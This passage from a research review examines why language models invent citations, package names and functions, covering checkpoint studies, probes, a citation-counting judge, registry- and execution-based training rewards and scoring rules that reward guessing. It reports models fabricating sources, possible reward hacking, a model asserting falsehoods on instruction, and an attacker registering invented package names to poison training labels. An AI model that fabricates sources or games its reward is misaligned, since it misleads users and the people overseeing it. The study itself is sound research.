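- **Unanswerable:** no right source exists. Naboulsi made up these items and rejected any whose title came close to a real one in wording or meaning.

The obscure questions were meant to distinguish between the two explanations. A model is unlikely to know an obscure source and cannot know a nonexistent one, so ignorance alone should produce similar behaviour in both cases. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise invention most on the obscure questions, where the incentive to invent a source should be strongest. This prediction is narrower than the reward-hacking explanation, because a judge who rewards any citation would encourage invention on unanswerable questions too.

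The twelve models were checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. They belong to three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family has a base model, a fine-tuned version, a preference-optimised version and a final release, which for Tülu 3 follows a round of reinforcement learning. Comparing stages within a family separates the effects of post-training from differences between base models.

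Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. The neutral prompt was the question alone. The others added a request for at least two academic citations, a request for at least three substantial paragraphs, or an instruction to admit uncertainty instead of guessing. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation, and an answer with no citations counted as clean. The citation checks made many mistakes, so the differences between groups are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

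### A rise that began with fine-tuning

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the last stage. The table shows the rates for all questions and prompts combined. The figures in brackets, calculated from Naboulsi's totals, are the approximate rates among answers that cited anything.

| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
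|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9% (44%) | 9% (49%) | 3% (64%) |
| Fine-tuned | 36% (58%) | 29% (43%) | 34% (62%) |
| Preference-optimised | 51% (64%) | 41% (48%) | 49% (65%) |
| Final | 53% (66%) | 41% (48%) | 49% (64%) |

In each family, 60% to 68% of the rise came with fine-tuning and nearly all the rest with preference optimisation. The final stage changed little. Reward hacking does not easily explain the rise during fine-tuning, because that stage teaches a model to imitate example answers and involves no judge. The models may have learned the habit from the examples, especially if models already trained on preferences wrote some of them, but the study did not test this. Reward hacking could still explain the later part of the rise, during preference optimisation.

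The bracketed figures suggest that post-training mostly taught these models to cite. Base models cited something in 5% to 21% of their answers, compared with 76% to 84% for the final releases. Among answers with citations, the final releases fabricated at about the same rate as the base models in two of the families, and at a higher rate only in the smallest model. The comparison is rough, because the few base answers with citations may be unusual. It still supports Naboulsi's warning that the low base rates do not show restraint, since those models were often ignoring the request.

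Naboulsi did not find the predicted concentration of fabrication on obscure questions. With each stage, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast on obscure questions as on well-known ones, but the 95% interval (0.98 to 1.21) included no difference. This was weak evidence, because Naboulsi had registered a plan to run 23 checkpoints and ran only 12, which left a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size.

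Naboulsi then added three of the missing checkpoints, following a rule that specified which ones to add and prohibited adding more if the result was disappointing. This raised the chance of detection to 83%, and the estimate moved slightly the other way, to 0.93. Invention on obscure questions still rose sharply, from 8.1% to 44.8%. So post-training made invention more common generally, and there is now moderate evidence that the increase was not concentrated on obscure sources.

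### What asking for citations does

In the clearest result, changing only the prompt to ask for citations raised the estimated fabrication rate of post-trained models from 34% to 74%. Asking only for longer answers raised it to 45%, so the extra room for citations in longer answers explains a minor part of the increase.

These sizes depend on the labels. The registered plan accepted every citation that the databases had confirmed, but many of those confirmations were wrong, so Naboulsi rechecked 6,852 of them and reported the results under both sets of labels. Under the original labels, asking for citations raised the rate from 32% to 57%, and the gap between asking for citations and asking for length was 13 points instead of 28. The effects were in the same direction under both sets.

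The three original base models fabricated less when asked for citations, mostly because they stopped citing; their combined rate fell from 9% to under 1%. But the rate for Qwen2.5-72B, a fourth base model among the added checkpoints, rose from 48% to 72%, much as in the post-trained models. Naboulsi does not know why. Developers sometimes mix instruction-style examples into pretraining, which would make a base model more like an assistant, but nobody has shown that this caused the rise.

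One invented citation is enough to make an answer count as fabricated, so citing more also raises the fabrication rate, even if each citation is no less reliable. Across the twelve checkpoints, answers with citations contained about 1.3 each under the neutral prompt and 2.2 when the prompt asked for citations. In the analysis with fifteen checkpoints, asking for citations changed the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Holding the number of citations fixed reduced that figure to 2.28, so much of the effect, but not all of it, comes from citing more.

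The next table shows how the four prompts compared for each type of question, with base and post-trained models combined.

| Question type | Neutral | Longer answer | Citations requested | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16% | 14% | 45% | 11% |
| Obscure but real | 29% | 30% | 51% | 8% |
| Unanswerable | 55% | 68% | 61% | 14% |

Asking for citations increased fabrication most on the well-known questions, where the models had the best chance of knowing the right source. The request was for two citations, and a model that knew the right source may not have known a second. On unanswerable questions, asking for a longer answer produced more fabrication than asking for citations, so the pattern in the combined results does not hold for every type of question.

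The increase was also steepest in law, where the rate rose from 18% to 54%. The starting rate looks low partly because many legal citations could not be checked. Even so, the pattern resembles Steven Schwartz's session with ChatGPT, which invented cases only after he asked for case law.

An instruction allowing uncertainty cut fabrication on every type of question, and by about three quarters on unanswerable ones. The models could evidently hold back more often than they did by default. But they also omitted some good citations, and the share of answers that cited something and contained no detected invention fell from about 34% to 21%. The instruction worked far better on some checkpoints than on others.

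### Signs of invention inside the model

Naboulsi also tested whether a model's internal state differs between real and invented citations, using a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The probe's accuracy is given as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen invented citation a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

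The first probe learned to separate true from false general statements, using 4,026 examples from two public question sets. It scored 0.947 on unseen statements but only 0.434 on citations that Tülu 3 8B had written. That is no better than guessing, since probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625. Naboulsi tried every layer of the model and got no score above 0.528.

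A second probe learned from the citations themselves. On citations from questions it had not seen, it scored 0.886, meaning it ranked the invented citation above the real one in about 89 of every 100 pairs. A probe trained to estimate question difficulty scored only 0.522, so the second probe was not simply detecting hard questions, although the measure of difficulty was crude, with only five levels.

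Something in the model's internal state therefore correlates with invention, but this does not show that the model represents a citation as fake. A probe that detected familiar titles might score just as well. The first probe's failure is more informative about the hope, in the training view, that learning not to invent names will make a model more truthful in general. If the same internal signal marked both false statements and invented citations, the first probe should have worked on both. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one small, compressed model. Naboulsi had planned to use a 70-billion-parameter model as the main test but could not afford the computing.

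### What a careless judge would reward

Reward hacking can occur only if a plausible reward favours answers that contain inventions. Naboulsi built a simple automatic judge whose only inputs were the number of citations in an answer, whether they were correctly formatted, and whether their authors and venues looked plausible. Naboulsi trained the judge on Tülu 3 answers, then used it to compare 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final release. It chose the final release's answer in 86% of pairs.

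Nearly all of this preference came from the number of citations. In the 904 pairs where both answers had the same number, the judge's preference for the final release dropped to 52%, and it scored 856 of those pairs as ties. The experiment shows that a judge that counts citations without checking them would favour the models that invent more. It does not show that convincing detail fools a judge, because realistic formatting and author names added almost nothing. No company is known to have trained a model with this judge, and the rewards used in real training may have worked differently.

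### Following instructions

Naboulsi takes seriously a rival explanation in which no reward is exploited. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model that obeys a request for two citations it can't check will invent some as a side effect. The request for longer answers rules out length, but not obedience, as the main cause. The drop in fabrication when the prompt allowed uncertainty fits this explanation well, because the models were again following the instruction.

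Obedience doesn't explain as easily why post-trained models fabricated in a third of their answers to the neutral prompt, which added no request for citations. But the questions were still about particular sources, so a model trying to be helpful would often name one. The two explanations also overlap. If a judge rewards a model for supplying two citations on request and never looks them up, training the model to obey also trains it to invent sources.

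Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven" to the question of whether fake citations are reward hacking. Proof would need an experiment that varies the reward, such as training two copies of a base model on the same data but including a citation check in the reward for only one. Until someone runs such an experiment, the timing of the rise makes imitation and obedience at least as plausible as reward hacking. Naboulsi's case for basing the reward on a lookup holds under all three explanations.

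The study has no data on misgrounded citations. Naboulsi intended to count them and considered them a clearer sign of reward hacking, because a model that cites a real work has not failed to recall one. But the instructions to the model that judged the citations did not include that category, so it recorded none.

### What AI companies report

All the checkpoints were open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may behave differently. In a pilot with Anthropic's Claude Haiku, a small closed model, asking for a longer answer raised fabrication more than asking for citations did, which is the reverse of the main result.

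The safety reports that AI companies publish with new models, called system cards, have recently described progress on hallucination, but they don't measure whether post-training teaches models to invent sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a test of factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and abstentions count as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, about the same as its predecessor Mythos 5 and better than all other Claude models.

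A model that is right on 60% of questions and wrong on 3% scores 0.57, the same as a model that answers more often and is right on 70% and wrong on 13%. Mythos 5.1 likewise abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Under this scoring, guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. That is a better incentive than scoring that never penalises errors, but it would still reward a model for naming a source it was only 60% sure of.

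Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 more often went along with instructions to assert things that contradicted its own stated beliefs, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model's written reasoning identified the claims as false but treated them as low in harm. This differs from inventing a citation because the instructions asked for the falsehood, but it shows that obedience can lead a frontier model to make false statements even when it has the relevant knowledge. However, the model misreported the contents of files and the completion of tasks less often than earlier models.

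OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors and was less likely to repeat the flagged one. These conversations were chosen to be hard, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary use. A second test, closer to the problem of invented sources, used tasks that would normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable. Sol's final message failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra's. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

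Results in other cards are similar. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 80% on honesty about false premises, up from 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. This test is the most similar of these to Naboulsi's unanswerable questions, and Mythos Preview still failed about a fifth of the time.

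None of these results measures how often models invent citations, so they neither confirm nor contradict Naboulsi's findings. But they make it unlikely that the best current models have rates as high as the 40% to 50% found in the final open models. The legal drafting tests described earlier are more direct evidence. GPT-5.1's rate in those tests was far lower, although it is a share of citations rather than of answers.

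The newest models may also fail in a way that such rates would not measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November card on an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on scientific problems. The card faults the model for "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance". This is a comment on the model's judgement, not a count of its citations, but it describes the kind of error that matters most on the harder-errors view.

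## Training with registries, execution and retrieval as the source of reward

Naboulsi's remedy for invented citations is to reward a model only for sources that a lookup confirms. Several teams have trained models on similar signals. Some looked up package names in a registry, some ran the model's code, and some compared its references with the papers it had just retrieved. The evidence is strongest for registries, because the teams that used them counted nonexistent package names before and after training.

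### Adaptive unlearning

Adaptive unlearning is the method that Spracklen and colleagues propose in *LLM Ghostbusters* for stopping a finished coding model from inventing packages. It is a kind of fine-tuning and not reinforcement learning, so no answer receives an overall score. Instead, the registry determines which words in an answer training should make more or less likely. The procedure is a loop:

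1. The model writes a program for each prompt, and a script then asks it which packages the program needs.
2. The script looks up each name in a copy of PyPI's list that the researchers saved before the experiments.
3. It marks every token as part of a real name, part of an invented name, or neither. The researchers call this a tri-mask.
4. The model trains on the marked answers several times before it writes new ones.
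5. When a prompt stops producing inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewords it. The new version must describe the same task and need the same packages.

Training minimises a loss, a number that is lower when the model behaves as intended. The loss has one part for each kind of mark:

L = 1.00 × L_retain + 1.25 × L_forget + 1.00 × L_reg

- **L_retain** covers the tokens of real names. It adds up −log p for these tokens, where p is the probability that the model gives each token after the text before it. Reducing this part makes the real names more likely.
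- **L_forget** covers the tokens of invented names. It can be written as log(1 + r^β), where r is the invented text's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β controls the strength of the suppression.
- **L_reg** covers all other tokens, including the prompt, code and punctuation. It has the same formula as L_retain and keeps the model close to its usual way of writing.

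With β = 1, L_forget starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.10 when the name is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.01 when it is a hundredth as likely. Training therefore gains little by suppressing the name further once it has become rare. Gradient ascent, a simpler method, has no such limit and can damage a model's other abilities. L_reg was also necessary. An early version of the method ignored the tokens that L_reg covers, and the model became much worse at coding and sometimes repeated itself without stopping.

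#### Results

The researchers tested two DeepSeek-Coder models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, on Python tasks. The table compares adaptive unlearning with gradient ascent and with partial model collapse, which trains a model on a selection of its own outputs. The coding score is the average share of problems solved on the first attempt across four benchmarks.

| Method | Invented names, 7B | Coding score, 7B | Invented names, 16B | Coding score, 16B |
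|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23% | 67.0 | 27.75% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 67.0 | 13.75% | 77.4 |
| Partial model collapse | 11.84% | 51.7 | 16.66% | 67.8 |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.56% | 68.6 | 6.13% | 73.2 |

On the smaller model, adaptive unlearning removed 88% of the inventions and left the average coding score intact. On the larger one, it removed 78% but lowered the score by about four points. Gradient ascent halved the larger model's rate of invention and barely changed its coding score, so the better method for that model depends on how much coding ability a developer would give up. The researchers suspect that the larger model did worse with adaptive unlearning because it uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for each token, which would scatter the training signal, but they did not test this.

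The starting rates are high because the researchers chose 20 training prompts that often led to invented packages. A more serious limitation is that the 40 test prompts are rewordings of those 20, two for each. For example, one training prompt is for code that wraps the interfaces of systemd, which manages services on Linux. The model had practised this task and learned which packages suit it before it was tested on the two rewordings. The experiment therefore shows that the improvement holds when a prompt is reworded, but not whether it would carry over to a new task.

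The rates are also based on packages the model listed when asked. For each test prompt, a script asked the model which packages its code required and which would be useful for the task, then counted the names in the answers. A model may behave differently when it writes an import line or an install command, which is where an invented name causes harm.

#### What the parts contribute

The researchers removed parts of the loss to see which ones mattered. On the 7B model, reinforcing real names alone left 12.1% of names invented and suppressing invented ones alone left 12.4%, compared with 2.56% for the two together. In one example, two invented names became very unlikely in answers about a web framework, while the real names `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` became almost certain. Suppression removes the bad answer, and reinforcement gives the model something to say instead. (`wsgiref` comes with Python,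 so nobody needs to install it, but a lookup doesn't consider that.)

On the 16B model, by contrast, reinforcement alone hardly helped (24.1%) and suppression alone produced nearly all of the reduction (7.1%). Using both terms still preserved more coding ability, with a score of 73 compared with 64 and 62 for the single terms.

Rewording the prompts also lowered the rate, from 10.7% without rewording to 3.9% with six rewordings per prompt and 6.3% with ten. The rate was 13.8% with one training pass on each batch of answers, 4.0% with 14 passes and 5.7% with 20. The main run also used 20 passes and six rewordings but reached 2.56%. Other settings or chance can therefore shift the result by a few points, which makes the exact figure less trustworthy than the large reduction.

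The change was only partly surgical, though the researchers describe it that way. They measured how far the model's probabilities had moved from the original using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For the 7B model, it was 0.08 on code and 1.42 on questions about packages, about 18 times as high. But it was also 0.99 on ordinary instructions, more than two thirds of the figure for packages, and the coding benchmarks would not show what had changed there.

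### Fine-tuning and model editing

As a simpler remedy, the researchers in the earlier study of 16 models removed the invented names from the models' answers and fine-tuned two models on the remaining examples, about 560,000 in all. In the DeepSeek model, the share of invented names fell from 16.14% to 2.66%. *PackMonitor* points out that adding retrieved information to the prompt lowered the same model's rate only to 12.24%. But fine-tuning also halved the model's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems.

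Model editing altered the models much less. Liu and colleagues, whose experiment on the boundary between real and invented packages was described earlier, changed only five small parts of each model, using 50 prompts at a time. Their loss resembles that of adaptive unlearning, except that the third term penalises changes in the model's behaviour on related prompts. An edit took about 83 seconds on average, after 24 seconds spent finding the parts to change.

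| Method | Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | Change in HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on filtered answers | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 2.7% | −26.1 points |
| Fine-tuning on filtered answers | CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% | 10.3% | −3.2 points |
| Model editing | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 44.1% | 17.1% | −1.4 points |
| Model editing | Qwen3 8B | 45.6% | 9.3% | −1.4 points |
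| Model editing | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 19.6% | +0.6 points |

The rates are not comparable across methods. Liu and colleagues' starting rates are high because they kept only prompts that produced an invented name in more than half of five attempts. Their test is harder in one respect than the one for adaptive unlearning, because it used between 409 and 934 prompts per model that were not rewordings of the training prompts. Editing removed about 80% of the inventions on the training prompts and 65% on the new ones. The result on new prompts is better evidence than the adaptive unlearning result that a model can learn something about package names in general, though the effect on written code was much smaller, which limits how far the finding generalizes.

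Fine-tuning probably reduced the model's coding ability so much in the trial because the training examples were lists of packages and nothing in the training preserved the rest of the model's behaviour. Adaptive unlearning and model editing both include a term to preserve it. When Liu and colleagues removed this term from their model-editing method, the edited models named fewer real packages and invented far more, at an average rate of 56% compared with 15% for the full method.

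#### Models that stop naming packages

A model can also achieve a low rate of invention by naming hardly any packages. Liu and colleagues therefore measured the share of answers that contained at least one real package. On new prompts, the full method raised that share slightly for two of the three models and lowered it for Qwen3. Some rival methods did far worse. ROME, a technique for rewriting single facts in a model, reduced the share of Llama's answers with an invented package from 84% to 16%, but afterwards only 1% of its answers named a real one.

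Full fine-tuning on the same 50 prompts failed in a similar way when the researchers asked for install commands. Llama stopped naming any packages, so its rate of invention dropped to zero. The same thing happened to Qwen3 when they used their own method without the term that reinforces real packages. They define the rate as zero for a model that names no packages, so these failures would look like perfect results if judged by the rate alone.

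Spracklen and colleagues don't report how many packages their trained models named or how many answers contained a real one. The web framework example suggests that the model replaced invented packages with real ones, and the reinforcement term encourages this. Their coding benchmarks can't confirm it, because all four scores come from HumanEval and MBPP, whose problems *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes as relatively short and self-contained. A model could do well on them after losing much of its knowledge of outside packages.

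### Running the code

Execution feedback needs no list of names, because the reward comes from running the model's programs. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) illustrates two kinds of failure with C++ programs. One program cleans up phone numbers but accepts some that the task rules out, and a test exposes the mistake. Another doesn't compile because a variable and a function have the same name.

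Most of the reinforcement learning described here uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same task, and the trainer scores each answer against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight programs pass their tests and earn a reward of 1, while six fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely.

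This signal is less precise than a registry label, because the tri-mask picks out the invented name, whereas a failed run counts against the whole program, including the correct lines. If all eight programs fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the task. That could happen often with invented packages, since 43% of the prompts repeated in the 16-model study produced the same invented name in all ten runs. A trainer can reduce the problem by giving partial credit or by returning the error message and letting the model try again.

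#### What execution catches

A Python program stops with an error when it tries to import a missing package or call a missing function. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), about training a model to do machine-learning engineering, describes a program that gave a PyTorch function an argument the function doesn't accept. The program crashed before the system could measure its performance, and the system returned the error message as feedback. Execution works here as a very detailed registry, because the library determines which functions and arguments exist.

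Mathematicians who write proofs in Lean, a proof checker, rely on a library of established theorems called Mathlib, and models often guess the names of those theorems wrongly. *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems for testing models, distinguishes this mistake from the misuse of a real theorem, for example when its conclusion doesn't have the form that the proof needs. A list of theorem names would catch only the first mistake. Lean rejects both, so it catches some of the errors that matter most on the harder-errors view.

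The reward may still not distinguish invented theorems from other errors. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), the model earns one reward if Lean accepts the whole proof and another if it doesn't, so an invented theorem, a misplaced bracket and a proof that takes too long all earn the same reward. Such training can make a model better at proving theorems without showing whether it invents fewer of them.

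#### What execution misses

A test can only check the code it runs. If a program calls an invented function in a branch that handles a rare error, and no test triggers that error, the program passes. Execution also doesn't check comments or explanations, so a program might pass even if it presents real code as the fictional thing the user asked for, a pattern Dasu and colleagues saw.

The result for packages depends on what the trainer has installed. A real package that is missing from the test environment causes the same error as an invented one, so the model may learn to avoid the real package. If the environment downloads packages from the live registry, an invented name that someone has registered will install and may cause no error.

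Rewarding the final outcome can even encourage broken code. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes a model that controlled a simulated robot by writing code in steps and could try again after an error. Code errors affected fewer than 5% of test episodes from round 11 to round 20 of training, but became the main cause of failure from round 21 to round 33. Some attempts had succeeded after several crashes, and the reward for success reinforced everything in them, including the code that crashed. The problem lasted for more than ten rounds even though the reward included a penalty of 0.05 for each failing piece of code. A coding agent that guesses function names until one works could pick up the same habit, although the study didn't look at invented names.

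#### Do models invent less after such training?

Running a model's code to decide its reward should discourage invented functions, but published studies mostly measure how many problems the trained models solve. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* compares rewards for correct syntax, for passing an automatic check without running the code, for similarity to a reference solution and for execution. It reports problems solved and training time, but not invented functions. *ReCode* (2025) trains models on functions that have changed between versions of a library, a common source of calls to things that no longer exist. Reinforcement learning harmed the models' general coding ability much less than supervised fine-tuning did, but the main measure was again the share of tasks solved.

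*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* reports that Gorilla, a model for writing API calls, produces far fewer hallucinations than ordinary prompting does. This is encouraging for training on functions in general, but it provides little evidence about execution feedback, because Gorilla's advantage also reflects its ability to use documentation supplied with the question.

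*Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) comes closest to counting invented names before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models to convert regulations (the "code" in the title) into a form that a computer can process, then counted the classes and functions in each output that did not appear in the reference answer. The average fell from 21.6 after fine-tuning to 18.6 after reinforcement learning, and the median fell from 15 to 14. The drop was small, but too consistent across the 68 regulations to be due to chance. Some of the functions missing from the reference answer may exist but be unnecessary, so this is not a count of invented names.

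*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) sorts failures in model-written hardware designs by how far a design gets before something goes wrong. Before reinforcement learning, many designs failed too early to reach their tests. Afterwards more of them compiled, but many then failed the tests because the models still lacked the knowledge to make the circuit do its job. The harder-errors view predicts this shift, though the early failures include many mistakes besides invented names.

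The study also found that how much problem-solving ability was lost depended on the model. One that had already been through general reinforcement learning kept solving all 107 problems it had usually solved before, while another did worse on 30 that it had usually solved.

The evidence on agents that call tools, such as a search engine or a company's ticketing system, conflicts. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trained small models to use Atlassian's workplace software, with a reward computed from their calls. By the end of training, none of the recorded calls were invented. But the study used only 6 to 12 training prompts for each type of task and did not test the models on new prompts.

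They also found faults in their own reward. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model got full marks on one task after making the same change nine times. A smaller model wrote an identifier in the correct format but didn't get the bonus for it because of a type error in the scoring code.

By contrast, *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that models hallucinated tools more often after reinforcement learning on tasks that combined reasoning with tools. For example, they called tools they did not have. Tool hallucination also increased after training on mathematics alone, without tools, so the models had not just become too eager to use tools. The researchers link the increase to stronger reasoning rather than to reinforcement learning itself, because they also saw it when a model learned to reason by imitating another. Rewarding correct answers can therefore leave a model inventing more in situations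 the reward doesn't cover.

### Rewarding citations

A reward for citations has to deal with the gaps in every index of papers. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to review scientific papers and another to write the authors' replies, and both had to search a collection of 593,092 computer science papers. A reference counts as grounded only if its title and identifier match a paper that the model retrieved during that session. This avoids the problem of gaps, because the list of retrieved papers is complete and the check doesn't have to establish whether a paper exists anywhere else.

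The rest of the reward depends on similarity to a human review, the required sections and length, a sensible number of searches, and agreement between the citations in the text and the reference list. If a single reference is ungrounded, the whole answer receives a penalty of 1.0. Su and colleagues argue that the penalty should be this severe because one fabricated reference destroys a review's credibility.

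On 1,000 held-out papers, the average grounding score rose from −0.82 to 0.86 for reviews and from −0.70 to 0.86 for replies. The positive scores imply that a fully grounded answer earns a bonus. If that bonus is 1.0 and no other scores are possible, the share of reviews with at least one ungrounded reference fell from about 91% to 7%. The models learned the format and how to use the search tool within 100 training steps, but grounding kept improving slowly for almost all of the roughly 800 steps.

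Su and colleagues call this score "Hallucination", but it penalises a model as heavily for citing a real and relevant paper from memory as for making one up. The general-purpose models in the comparison, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all had negative scores, and some of their ungrounded references were presumably real. Su and colleagues still see occasional fabricated citations or misattributed claims in their models' output, and they want a measure that detects these errors explicitly.

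The reward doesn't check whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. A model could get the maximum score for grounding by citing any paper from its search results. The similarity score might discourage this a little, but it excludes the reference list.

Human judges don't seem to have penalized GPT-5.2 much for ungrounded references. They preferred its reviews to human ones in 90% of comparisons, even though its grounding score was −0.46, and preferred the trained model's reviews to human ones in 85%. The gap between 90% and 85% means little, because all the published percentages are multiples of five, which suggests as few as 20 comparisons per model. A reward that imitated the judges' preferences would have done little to discourage ungrounded references.

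#### Choosing among retrieved papers

*ATTRICITE* makes fabrication impossible, rather than penalising it, by letting the model answer only with a paper it has retrieved. The model has five actions to search for and choose a paper, and it receives a reward of 1 for the paper that the passage's author cited and 0 for anything else. Training on 350 passages raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on passages from later papers. GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7% with the same tools, and the best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 72.0%.

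Because the model must retrieve a paper before choosing it, its accuracy is the product of two rates:

accuracy = share of cases in which the search finds the cited paper × share of those in which the model picks it

This rose from 58.6% × 84.2% = 49.4% before training to 68.1% × 87.7% = 59.8% after. The model mainly became better at searching. It also improved by 11 points on biomedical passages, though all its training passages came from computer science, so it learned more than which papers computer science tends to cite.

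Training could not lower the fabrication rate, because even the untrained model could not submit an invented paper. About 40% of the trained model's attempts still ended with the wrong paper or no answer. The restriction thus replaces an invented citation with a possibly misgrounded one, and the training addresses that harder problem. The researchers didn't compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on successful searches, which might have worked equally well.

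#### Rewards for individual claims

Both of these citation rewards treat an answer as either right or wrong, which is crude for a text that makes several claims. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) uses claim-level rewards to train a customer support agent. The final agent had a hallucination rate of 8.6%. Without training, the best improved instructions lowered the rate by ten points to 58.6%, but the agent answered what the customer wanted less often.

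Training was clearly more effective than prompting here, which supports using grounded rewards to improve factual accuracy. But the measure covers unsupported statements in general and doesn't count invented products, policies or people separately, so it can't show whether these fell more or less than other errors.

### When an attacker registers the name

Any reward that relies on a registry is wrong wherever the registry is wrong, and an attacker can cause some of these errors through the oracle poisoning that Spracklen and colleagues describe. In adaptive unlearning, if an attacker registers an invented name before training begins, its tokens move from L_forget to L_retain, so training makes the name more likely instead of less.

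An attacker gains most by registering the names that models invent most often, which are also the names that the training loop will encounter and reinforce most often. If the researchers measured the trained model against the same list, they would not see the problem in the results, because the attacker's package would count as real and the rate of invention would appear to have fallen.

Execution feedback has the same weakness if the test environment installs packages from the live registry. The attacker's package could contain working functions alongside malicious code, so that programs using it pass their tests. The malicious code would also run on the trainer's machines, unless they were properly isolated.

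Spracklen and colleagues reply that training should use a saved copy of the registry, audited for such packages. They don't describe how to do the audit. Saving a copy prevents later registrations from affecting the labels, but the audit has to find the packages already there. PyPI is too large for people to inspect every package, though an auditor could start with the much shorter list of names that the model produces.

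The labeling rule in the model-editing study partly guards against attackers who register the names that models invent. Liu and colleagues accept a package only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. If an attacker tests a newly released model and registers the names it invents, the rule still labels those names as invented. It doesn't exclude a name that an attacker registered years ago because an older model kept inventing it. The rule also labels genuine new packages as invented, which matters little for a model answering from memory but more for one that can search.

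Citation indexes can include works that don't exist even if nobody tampers with them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of cited works on Google Scholar that lead to no publication. A reward that accepted any title in such an index would teach models to repeat the invented titles that are copied most widely. Su and colleagues' collection is safer in this respect because they built each entry from the text of a paper rather than from other papers' reference lists.

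## Whether such training makes a model more honest in general

A model can stop inventing names without becoming honest, because there are several ways to avoid the penalty. Take Steven Schwartz's request for federal rulings that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the Montreal Convention's time limit. A model trained not to invent cases could reply in any of these ways:

- **It names a real case.** It cites *In re Rimstat*, which exists but is about sanctions for misconduct by lawyers.
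- **It admits ignorance.** It says that it does not know of any such ruling.
- **It names nothing.** It discusses bankruptcy and time limits in general terms and cites no case.

A lookup would find nothing wrong with any of these replies. But the training view needs a model to be honest in the sense of not stating or implying more than it has grounds for. By that standard, citing *Rimstat* is no better than inventing a case, because it implies support that isn't there. The general discussion contains no false claim, but Schwartz could still assume that such rulings exist, as he did after ChatGPT's first reply. He would learn where the model's knowledge ends only from the admission of ignorance.

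Published methods for training models on package names mostly teach them to name real packages or, when the training goes wrong, to name nothing. Adaptive unlearning, for example, never rewards a model for saying "I don't know". Spracklen and colleagues mention work by Tan and colleagues that does teach models to admit uncertainty as part of unlearning, because a model that has unlearned one false answer may otherwise replace it with another.

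### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because most tests reward it. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still earns 0, the expected score of a guess is:

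p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). The table shows this threshold for four penalties, along with the expected scores for a model that is 30% likely to be right and one that is 80% likely.

| Penalty for an error | Guessing pays above | Expected score at 30% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.60 |
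| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −1.00 |

The 2025 paper pairs the 75% confidence threshold with a penalty of 2 for wrong answers, but its formula gives 3. Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0.75 and a wrong answer scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 75%.

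Kalai and colleagues want each test question to include the penalty for a wrong answer. No single confidence threshold suits every use, and a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it isn't given.

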